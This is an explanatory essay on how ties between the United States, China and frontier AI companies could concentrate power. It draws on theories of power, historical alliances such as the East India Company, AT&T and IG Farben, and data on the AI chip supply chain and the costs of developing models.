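# Concentration of power through ties between superpowers and technology companies

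## What it means for power to be concentrated

Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations can decide what happens to many others. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given it a new form, because a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and two superpowers, the United States and China, have more authority over those companies than any other state. People who study these frontier AI companies disagree about whether governments or companies are gaining from the arrangement, and about whether it could end with a small group in control of nearly everything. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "power" loosely.

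### Command and structure

Most definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from him when they define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. English translations of Weber often describe power as the "probability" of getting one's way. The political scientist Stefano Guzzini prefers "chance" (Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*), and the difference matters because an actor may have a chance and not use it. For example, a supplier that has never cut off a customer still has power over that customer if the customer acts with that possibility in mind.

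Weber also located power in a relation between people, so nobody can stockpile it. In a well-known example that Guzzini retells, a sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier himself, he may stop because soldiers obey sentries, not because of the gun. If he came hoping to die, the gun gives the sentry no power over him. Similarly, a government's threat to cancel a contract gives it power over a company only to the extent that the company needs the contract.

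The simplest kind of power is direct command. The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A manager who makes a cashier work on a Saturday she would otherwise have off has this kind of power.

Structural power is harder to see. If the only bus company in a valley moves its last departure to six o'clock, the shops close earlier, the evening class folds, and people without cars turn down late shifts, even though the company has ordered nobody to do anything. The British political economist Susan Strange gave the idea its standard form in *States and Markets* (1988), whose central passage Gwynn quotes in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*. Strange defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done" and traced it to control over people's security, the production of goods,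 the supply of credit, and knowledge. She thought knowledge was the hardest of these to explain in terms of states, because control over it may lie partly beyond the reach of any political authority.

Strange disagreed with colleagues who believed that the United States had lost its dominance. She was already counting the state and its companies together when she argued that the American government "and the corporations dependent upon it" had kept their structural power, whatever they chose to do with it.

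Critics object that some versions of the concept of structural power infer power from benefit. A start-up may grow rich using a rival's computers yet depend entirely on that rival. Guzzini answers that an account of power in a society should still include the advantages that the system regularly gives some people, even if those people neither created nor control these advantages. But he cautions that saying a country won because of its structural power explains little until someone shows how its position led to the result.

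### Four kinds of power, and how one becomes another

Power can be divided into economic power (over money, jobs and goods), political power (over rules and their enforcement), military power (over organised force) and power over information (over what people know and believe). In *Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) gave almost the same list: wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion. He denied that any one of them was the source of the rest, and compared power to energy, which keeps passing from one form into another.

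Money can become political power. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI, put nearly $300 million into Donald Trump's 2024 election campaign and afterwards received wide authority over the federal administration, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a May 2025 column by the political analyst Ian Bremmer. The same column describes a commercial service becoming military power. In 2022 SpaceX kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites, but Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Governments also turn political power into private income when they award contracts or licences. Control over an information channel becomes political power when it allows someone to tilt what voters learn about a candidate.

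Russell's comparison of power with energy fails in one respect, because power has no common unit. Guzzini credits this objection to the French thinker Raymond Aron, who argued that money lets economists put different aims on one scale and that politics has no equivalent. Nuclear weapons, for example, are of little help in getting another state to change its monetary policy. When the United States lost in Vietnam despite its military strength, some scholars explained that it had lacked the will to use its power. Guzzini objects that such an explanation would fit any result. It therefore makes little sense to add up a company's cash, users and contracts into one score, and any claim that the company can turn one kind of power into another needs its own evidence.

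### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs call a situation "extreme" only if it has three components: acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. AI first enables one actor or a small group to acquire power of any of the four kinds. That actor or group then uses the power to severely disempower most people. Finally, the disempowerment becomes self-sustaining, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

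Someone can gain power by having better access than others to the best AI models or to the chips and data centers that run them. They can also use AI to amplify an advantage they already have, as when a government adds AI to an existing security service. A country or company might pull ahead gradually over years, or much faster in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Or someone might suddenly take over finished systems by hacking them, seizing them under a law, or making them loyal to particular people.

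Disempowerment can take the form of a coup or a captured regulator, but also of lost wages, automated surveillance or manipulated news. Entrenchment is the hardest component to satisfy. Stead and Hobbs describe several routes to it: a self-reinforcing lead in AI, values built into AI systems that outlast the people who chose them, a society too dependent on the systems to switch them off, and rulers who no longer need other people's cooperation.

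Stead and Hobbs set no threshold for "severely" in their definition. By "most people" they seem to mean most of humanity, since they write of *global* disempowerment. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a slightly different standard. Its *Extreme power concentration* is about the worry that a handful of people end up making all of the important decisions about the future. Seizing even the most powerful government would not meet that standard, because no single institution makes all those decisions today.

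Three imaginary cases show how strict the definition is. They leave out AI for now because the other conditions determine which cases meet the definition.

A rich monopolist in a country with working courts has gained economic power at customers' expense, but those customers can still vote, sue, organise and work for somebody else, and a legislature can break the company up. Power is concentrated here, but the concentration is reversible and people are not generally disempowered. That would change if the owner's money bought the judges and legislators, or if the company came to pay most of the state's taxes, so that officials had more reason to please it than to please voters. 80,000 Hours takes this second possibility seriously for a future in which AI companies supply most government revenue.

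A one-party state with rivals inside its elite comes closer to concentrated power. Its leaders hold political and military power and much of the power over information, and most citizens are severely disempowered, with no say in who governs them. Yet the leader depends on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a plot. Sometimes a plot needs very few people. In 1967, according to 80,000 Hours, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Leaders also die, and foreign rivals apply pressure. These threats leave the regime open to challenge, and it rules only part of humanity. But they don't give ordinary citizens a voice, and a palace coup may just replace one narrow group with another.

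The hardest case is a company whose product every army needs. It has structural power in Strange's sense, because it can set terms for heavily armed customers. That power is greater if the product is a satellite link or a remotely hosted AI model, which works only while the supplier keeps it running, than if it is a rifle, which works for whoever holds it. The company disempowers nobody until it uses its position, and it keeps that position only until the armies find a substitute. It also has offices, factories and staff on some state's territory. If that state can compel the company, it has a hold over every other army through the company. If it can't, the company is something like a power in its own right.

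### The present baseline, and what a frontier model needs

The world today is very unequal, but power is still far less concentrated than it could be. 80,000 Hours counts more than 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and almost six billion living in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. 80,000 Hours bases the company figure on Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of world output of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while output counts only the value added. 80,000 Hours gives no source for the country figure, which is best treated as approximate.

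Shares of output also do not measure structural power. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is well under the 1% threshold, but it makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs.

Training a frontier model means running an enormous quantity of data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. The chips sit in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Each use of the finished model also takes chips and electricity. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute. Developers also need researchers and engineers with the right skills, who are scarce, and they need money well before any revenue arrives. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok-4, the most expensive model to train at the time of the estimate. Most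 of the money is private. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal reports that American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal contrasts this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries.

### Who is gaining power?

Private money on that scale could suggest that companies are overtaking states. Bremmer argued this in 2021, before the current AI boom, in "The Technopolar Moment". In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he summarises his argument that a few technology companies had come to behave like sovereigns because they own, and write the rules for, the digital space in which people increasingly live. His main example was what followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without any government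 telling them to, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer conceded that older corporate giants had also shaped policy, but said they had worked in physical space and through governments. The view still has defenders, including Newman (2026), who holds in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era.

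Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in the magazine *Foreign Policy* within weeks, arguing that states would remain more powerful than technology companies. Clifford, in *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains*, quotes Walt's shortest version of the argument: "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Walt points out that companies have limited liability and legal personhood because governments grant them. In a financial crisis or after a terrorist attack, people turn to the government, not to the head of Apple. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had decided to block the sales. States can also use force legitimately.

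Neither man's best example fully proves his case. Trump lost his accounts but won back the presidency in 2024. Huawei's trouble shows a government's strength, but that government could cut Huawei off only because a few companies made chips that Huawei could not replace. Bremmer had granted that servers, staff and money sit on territory that states control, so the two men agreed more than their titles suggest. They disagreed about whether governments would be able and willing to use that control.

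By May 2025 Bremmer was arguing, in "The Technopolar Paradox", the essay behind his GZERO Media column, that state and technological power are fusing. Governments had reasserted themselves with export bans, blacklists and industrial subsidies. Technology leaders, meanwhile, had found that they could not fully scale AI without state support, and some who once hoped to escape the state now wanted to capture it. In Bremmer's view, Chinese companies serve the Communist Party's goals, while in the United States a narrow group of technology leaders shapes public policy. He expects both arrangements to bring more control and less accountability. His American evidence relies heavily on Musk, though, and one man's position in one administration is weak support for a claim about a whole system.

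*Digital disintegration*, an essay on the rise of rival technology blocs, describes the same export controls and platform bans as attempts by states to confront the power of private AI firms. In this view, states and firms remain rivals even when they cooperate.

Segal also treats the matter as unsettled, and cites the quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 as a sign that no stable balance exists. The three views imply different outcomes. If companies are becoming sovereign, one of them should be able to refuse a determined government and carry on much as before. If states remain in charge, a company that refuses should have to give way or suffer serious harm. If the two are fusing, open refusals should become rare, because the people in a position to refuse will have too much to gain from agreeing.

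## How earlier alliances between states and dominant companies worked and ended

Governments have depended on very large companies before, on terms that varied widely. This section covers four cases: the English East India Company, which governed much of India; the British telegraph cable firms and the radio company that the US Navy helped create to compete with them; the American telephone monopoly AT&T; and IG Farben, the German chemical combine that supplied the Nazi regime. For each case, it describes what the state and the company gave each other, which of them could command the other, and what ended or limited the arrangement.

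### The East India Company

The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Ships took about five months to get there, so the Crown also gave the Company powers of government that were hard to exercise from England. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traces these powers through the charters. The Company could make laws and punish offenders. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. In exchange, England got a growing trade, and later an empire, without directly paying for or running either.

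The historian Philip Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that the East India Company was a kind of government well before it won the Battle of Plassey, and with it control of Bengal, in 1757, because it already collected taxes, waged war, founded colonies and looked after public health. Older histories present the Company as a group of traders who became rulers almost by accident after that battle. In a review of the book, Peers (2012) points to the town council of Madras, which from 1687 had a mayor and twelve aldermen, and to the Company officials there who decided which residents could carry an umbrella.

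The state and the Company had not settled who could command whom. In the 1680s the Company's directors held that the authority of Crown and Parliament extended only to England, Wales and the town of Berwick. They told their staff in India to obtain permits from the Mughal emperors in the Company's name, not the English nation's. But the Company could not protect its sea lanes alone, and Peers notes that it gave up some autonomy whenever it turned to the Royal Navy for help.

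The conquest of Bengal upset this balance. In 1765 the Company gained the right to tax some 10 million Bengalis, about twice the population of England. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had an army of 50,000 men, and by 1800 its forces were larger than England's. Srivastava read the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders and concludes that after the conquest they stopped seeing their authority as lent by the Crown and came to see it as their own right. The directors discussed the subject most in 1773, when Parliament tried to take some of that authority away, so part of the pattern may reflect self-defence rather than a new belief.

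Parliament was able to impose oversight on the Company when the Company ran out of money. In 1767 the directors had agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year to drop its claim to the revenues of Bengal. Within three years, after wars, corruption and the loss of American tea sales to smugglers, they could not pay. In 1772 the prime minister, Lord North, audited the Company and offered a £1.5 million rescue if it accepted oversight. The Act of 1773 installed a governor-general, but the Company kept a majority on his council. North also left unsettled who owned Bengal. The Company had friends in Parliament, and Indian wealth reached Britain mainly through its monopoly.

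An Act of 1784 went further by setting up six commissioners to supervise Indian affairs alongside the directors and forbidding the Company to pursue conquest. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, still kept starting wars on his own authority. Parliament had asked the directors to remove him in 1782. They agreed that August but changed their minds in October, because he was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas and they thought it a bad moment to replace him.

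The Company stopped trading in 1833 and became solely an administrator. In 1857 its Indian soldiers mutinied and much of northern India rebelled. One rough estimate puts Indian deaths from the rebellion, and the hunger and disease that came with it, at 800,000. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858. By then Indians had suffered under Company rule for a century. Their taxes went to the Company's shareholders and wars, and tax collection continued during a famine around 1770 that killed a large part of Bengal's population.

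### Telegraph cables and the founding of RCA

Before 1907 every telegram between continents went through an undersea cable. British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's cable network in 1908, against 19.5 percent for American firms and 9.4 percent for French ones, according to historian Daniel Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*. Many foreign cables also passed through Britain or its colonies. The British government could therefore read, censor or stop other countries' telegrams, and it first did so during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. In turn, the cable firms gained the protection of a government whose ships could cut any rival's cables in wartime. France and Germany tried to build their own networks around the turn of the century, but cables cost too much and the British could still cut them.

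Radio offered a way around the cables, and after the First World War the US Navy worried that Britain would dominate radio too. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, then the best machine for sending radio signals across an ocean, which the American company General Electric made. Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters and later added $1 million for development costs. Howeth (1963), a retired naval captain, gives the Navy's side of what happened next in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*. On 7 April 1919 Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met Owen Young of General Electric in New York. Bullard told Young that President Wilson was interested in the matter, and pleaded for an American radio monopoly. According to Hooper's own account in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, Young decided that it would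 be unpatriotic to go on with the sale.

General Electric gave up the Marconi deal and was left with a costly machine and no buyer. Navy officers proposed a new American company and helped draft a government charter that would have made it a monopoly. The Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, preferred government ownership and put off a decision. General Electric went ahead without the charter, bought out the British shareholders of Marconi's American branch, and in October 1919 incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Its directors and officers had to be US citizens, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than a fifth of its shares. The board invited Bullard to present the government's views at its meetings, and he attended 29 of 32. Headrick calls RCA a company founded by General Electric and the US Navy. On Howeth's evidence, the Navy supplied the idea and the pressure, but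 without a charter it had no legal means of directing the company.

RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes, an essential radio part, to competing communications firms or to shipowners who did not lease or buy its equipment or use its maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that several people at RCA were set on a monopoly, and a month later that its staff were starting to dictate to the Navy what equipment it could have. Young asked for patience. RCA eased its terms in 1922, with conditions, but kept suing other users and makers of tubes. Howeth, a naval historian, blames this on former Marconi managers whom RCA had kept on. His account may favor the Navy, which had itself asked for a monopoly. In 1932 a federal antitrust suit forced General Electric and Westinghouse, another large shareholder, to give up their stakes in RCA.

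RCA did work as a move against Britain, though. By 1923 it carried 30 percent of North Atlantic traffic and half of Pacific traffic. Headrick attributes this more to the cables being full than to better technology, since a company could build a radio station much faster than it could lay a cable.

Shortwave radio then ended the cable firms' dominance. In 1924 Marconi's engineers showed that it could reach Australia from England for most of the day. A shortwave transmitter cost one-twentieth as much as a long-wave station of equal reach and used one-fiftieth of the electricity. Within six months, the British Post Office's shortwave service took 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia. The largest cable group announced that it would shut down and sell its cables. The government refused to allow this and merged all of Britain's overseas telecommunications, public and private,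 into a single company so that income from radio would pay for the cables. Keeping them cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, but they gave Britain secure lines in the Second World War, when its enemies regularly failed to keep their radio messages secret.

### AT&T and the Defense Department

In the middle of the twentieth century, AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which used research from the group's laboratory, Bell Labs. AT&T and these companies made up the Bell System. The government allowed the monopoly and regulated its rates, which gave AT&T a dependable return. AT&T also did a great deal of military work. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar, and the Bell System went on to build missiles and run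 Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories.

The Federal Communications Commission had formal authority over AT&T but often deferred to it. AT&T banned customers from using attachments it had not supplied. The Commission upheld the ban even against the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private, until an appeals court overruled it. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* describes a letter that a Commission lawyer drafted for the Justice Department in 1955. In one paragraph, the lawyer acknowledged that the Commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them. The commissioners deleted that paragraph before the letter went out.

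The Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. In early 1952 AT&T, with the Defense Department's support, got the case frozen by arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. President Eisenhower's Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, later asked AT&T to suggest concessions it could make "with no real injury". The Defense Secretary wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric would harm the nation's vital interests. The two sides settled in January 1956 through a consent decree that largely followed the concessions AT&T had suggested. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents to almost anyone free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Three years later a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

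In one respect the subcommittee was too harsh. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) studied the 7,820 patents that the decree opened up, 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of the inventions that follow from a patent. The economists compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit began with 70,180 patents owned by others, matched by publication year, field of technology and number of citations up to 1949. They looked at how citations to the two groups changed between 1949–1954 and 1955–1960, leaving out Bell's citations of its own work.

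Citations to the two groups of patents moved together until 1954. From 1955, when news of the likely settlement was already spreading, other companies cited the Bell patents more often. The average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17 percent more than the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the decree. Young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and everyone else by about 6 percent. The extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion, but that figure assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree.

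Watzinger and colleagues found evidence that the rise in citations came from wider access to Bell's patents, even though AT&T's licensing policy was already fairly liberal. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had the right to use the patents and gained nothing from the decree, did not cite them more afterwards. Engineers who left Bell to join or found other firms don't explain the rise either, since citations by former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell. The ban on AT&T entering other industries may also have encouraged start-ups, which now knew that it would never compete with them. But the study compared Bell's patents with others from the same fields, which should remove much of that effect.

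Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A manufacturer could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had predicted in 1954 that licensing would be "only good window dressing". The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

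In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, still seeking the separation of Western Electric. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, as did the Reagan administration. This time the official in charge, William Baxter, refused to drop the case. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and it completed the breakup in January 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that telecommunications patents then rose by 19 percent compared with patents in similar technologies. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, but other companies more than made up for it. The earlier opening of Bell's patents had not led to such an increase. By 1986 Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases had dropped from 92 to 58 percent.

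### IG Farben

In Germany, IG Farben lost most of its freedom to the state, whereas in the first three cases the state had trouble controlling a company it needed. IG Farben, formed by a merger in 1925, was the largest chemical company in Europe. It had spent heavily on a process for making petrol from coal, but the petrol cost far more than imported fuel. In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler took office, the government guaranteed to cover IG Farben's costs for synthetic petrol for ten years, plus a 5 percent return on its capital. The state took any profit above that. The agreement secured a buyer for IG Farben's uncompetitive petrol and gave the regime a fuel supply that a foreign navy could not cut off.

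At this stage the arrangement was still a bargain, but it became less of one as the government took control of the foreign currency, raw materials and labour that IG Farben needed. Private owners could also see what happened to those who held back. When steelmakers were reluctant to use low-grade German ore in 1937, Hermann Göring, who ran the rearmament programme known as the Four Year Plan, set up a state steelworks to use it. By 1938 IG Farben had removed its Jewish directors. Historians still disagree about how freely German firms could refuse a particular contract, but no firm could refuse to work with the regime altogether.

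The German government and IG Farben influenced each other. Carl Krauch, an IG Farben executive, joined the staff of the Four Year Plan in 1936 and took charge of its chemical production two years later. His plans relied on the processes his company knew best. But Hitler and Göring set the goals, and an executive inside the government could win contracts for his firm without gaining any say over whether Germany went to war.

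In 1941 IG Farben began building a fuel and rubber plant beside Auschwitz, using concentration camp prisoners as labour. Thousands died from the work, or in the gas chambers once they were too weak to continue. The company shared responsibility despite the state's dominance, because its managers chose the site and paid the SS for the prisoners. The alliance ended with Germany's defeat in 1945. The Allies seized IG Farben, and an American court at Nuremberg convicted 13 of its executives in 1948. Watzinger and Schnitzer date the company's breakup to 1952.

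### How long control took, and who paid

| Alliance | Time to regain control | What brought the change | Who bore the cost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 8 years from the Bengal tax grant to the first Act, 93 to Crown rule | Near-bankruptcy, then rebellion | Indian taxpayers, soldiers and famine victims |
| Cables and RCA | About 5 years from shortwave to the British merger; 13 from RCA's founding to the 1932 settlement | A cheaper technology in Britain; a lawsuit in the United States | Telegraph users, shipowners, rival radio makers |
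| AT&T | 35 years from the first suit to the breakup | A lawsuit | Telephone users, shut-out manufacturers |
| IG Farben | The state dominated within a few years; the alliance lasted until 1945 | Military defeat | Prisoners, forced labourers, the regime's other victims |

These periods depend on what counts as control. Britain had a governor-general in Bengal by 1773, for example, but a decade later it could not stop him from starting wars.

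These alliances could end without a war or a financial crisis. RCA's owners gave up their stakes during the Depression, but because of an ordinary lawsuit, and AT&T agreed to its breakup in peacetime while it was profitable. A company short of money was easier for the state to deal with, as Lord North found with the East India Company. War destroyed the German alliance only because Germany lost, and more often it protected the company. The East India Company's directors kept Hastings because of the Maratha war, and the Korean War gave AT&T a reason to delay the case against it.

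The companies were strongest when the government was divided. The East India Company had supporters in Parliament, and the Defense Department argued for AT&T against the Justice Department. RCA owed its existence to naval officers, although the Secretary of the Navy preferred another plan. IG Farben also had a man inside the government, but he could not protect it from a dictatorship that tolerated no rival authority. This pattern fits Bremmer's picture of state and corporate power fusing better than it fits a contest between two separate sides. It also means that when a company is able to resist the government, one part of the government may be resisting another.

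Most of the people these alliances harmed had little or no say in them. Bengalis could not vote for the Parliament that debated their taxes, and prisoners at Auschwitz had no rights. American telephone users could vote, which may be one reason they suffered nothing worse than high prices and limited choice.

### Why these cases do not make a rule

All of these alliances ended, but they were chosen partly for that reason, so comparing them cannot show that such alliances usually end. The cases are also not fully independent. AT&T bought a million RCA shares in 1920, and the 1956 decree excluded RCA and two other firms from its free licences. Breakups are too rare for reliable statistics. Watzinger and Schnitzer count AT&T's as the only breakup of a monopolist under the main US monopoly law in a hundred years. Nobody can say how long the Company would have governed India if its soldiers had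 not rebelled.

Even a single case can disprove the claim that a state cannot control a company it depends on. AT&T was vital to the military but still had to accept a breakup, and IG Farben took orders from a state that depended on its product.

Software companies differ from the East India Company in several ways, some of which give them less power and some more. The Company had land, taxpayers and an army, and instructions took months to reach it. AI companies have no land, taxpayers or army, and an official can reach their executives by telephone in minutes. But the companies can withdraw a remotely hosted model from every customer at once.

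The 1956 remedy would also be hard to apply to AI. A patent publicly describes an invention, so a skilled firm with a licence could build on Bell's transistor patents. A firm with a licence to use a frontier AI model's design would still need the trained model, the chips and the electricity. Unlike a telephone network, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost once its developer publishes it, and no court can take the copies back.

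The first AT&T case took seven years to settle, whereas today's best AI model can be out of date within one. Shortwave ruined the cable firms, which did not own it. Fast change could also ruin a dominant AI company, but this is less likely because frontier AI companies are the most likely to invent whatever replaces their current models.

The older companies also needed large numbers of people. AT&T had 598,000 employees in 1956, and the East India Company ruled through Indian soldiers who could turn their weapons on it and eventually did. A company that could do the same work with AI would depend on far fewer people who could refuse.

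## Why a few firms and states hold the means of building advanced AI

AI models depend on a long supply chain. One company builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and another uses them to make chips to a third company's designs. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, where AI developers train their models and run them for customers. At some of these stages one company dominates, while at others there are several strong competitors, most of them American.

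### The supply chain, stage by stage

The most advanced chips have circuits so fine that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ASML's executives signalled that they had room to raise prices, although the company's largest customer, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was resisting. The executives also planned to make roughly 30 percent more of ASML's most important machines in each of the next two years. In October ASML still could not keep up with demand from AI, according to *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (Euronews, 2026).

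TSMC makes chips that other firms design. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5 percent of this contract chipmaking, and its share of the most advanced chips is around 90 percent. Samsung of South Korea was second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to Focus Taiwan. An AI chip also needs a special kind of fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. The part that does the calculations accounted for 13 or 14 percent.

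The American company Nvidia leads in chip design, but estimates of its share vary. Stead and Hobbs put its share of AI chip sales by value at 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80 percent. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share at about three-fifths when measured by computing power.

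The estimates differ partly because Nvidia's chips are expensive. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and did not sell them to others until 2026, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values them at what Google pays its suppliers. In late 2024, one TPU model had about 93 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 on paper, but Epoch AI valued it at about $4,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. Nvidia's share by value is a better guide to its income, while its share by computing power better indicates how much the world's AI depends on it.

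Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone holds around 25 percent, and about three quarters of that is its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also the three largest cloud companies, which rent computers to others.

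Developers of frontier models don't necessarily own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100 equivalents, with Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence ranges.

| Developer | Compute used | Range | Main source of chips |
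|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

These add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the roughly 16 million then in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

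Developers also need a way to reach users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, mostly through a product it built. Google can put its models into a search engine people already use, and Microsoft can put AI into its office software. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that once a customer has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products, leaving may be expensive, even if a rival has a better model.

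The United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15 percent, according to Segal. This measures large AI computing installations, which use the type of chip Nvidia sells. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at around ten to one, rather than the five to one those shares imply, and the resulting lead in models at about seven months. Chinese compute is hard to count, partly because some chips are smuggled in, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates. On either figure, no third country comes close. But neither superpower has the whole supply chain on its own territory, and both would struggle to replace the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies near the start of it.

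### Why large developers have lower costs

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If F is a developer's yearly spending on research and training, q its number of users, and c the cost of serving one user for a year, then the average yearly cost per user is F/q + c. As q grows, this average falls towards c.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of its compute went to research and training and half to serving users. That implies roughly $8 billion for each. With a billion users, OpenAI would spend about $8 per user on serving them, and its average total cost would be about $16 per user. A rival that spent as much on research and training, and the same $8 to serve each user, would have an average cost of about $88 per user with 100 million users and $808 with 10 million.

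This calculation includes only compute costs and assumes every user costs the same to serve, although a programmer who runs AI agents all day costs far more than someone who asks for a recipe. But it shows why a small company cannot easily match both OpenAI's research budget and its prices.

The calculation also shows that the advantage of size is limited. If OpenAI doubled its users to two billion, its average cost would fall only from $16 to $12, and no amount of growth could bring it below $8. This is because every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy. Fixed costs can therefore explain why there are few frontier developers, but they don't imply that only one will survive.

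But a developer needs more users when F, the fixed cost of research and training, rises. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. If research and training again took half of that, a rival with 100 million users would need $250 per user to match it, plus the cost of serving them.

High fixed costs also protect companies earlier in the supply chain. A chip factory costs billions of dollars before it makes its first chip. Nvidia has spent years developing CUDA, ready-made software for programming its chips, and can supply it to one more customer for almost nothing. Koh explains that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia, which makes switching inconvenient even if another company's chips are cheaper or faster.

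### Money, staff and investment in one another

A developer with many users can spend its revenue on more compute, use it to train a better model, and so attract more users. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. It then agreed to rent a data centre from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

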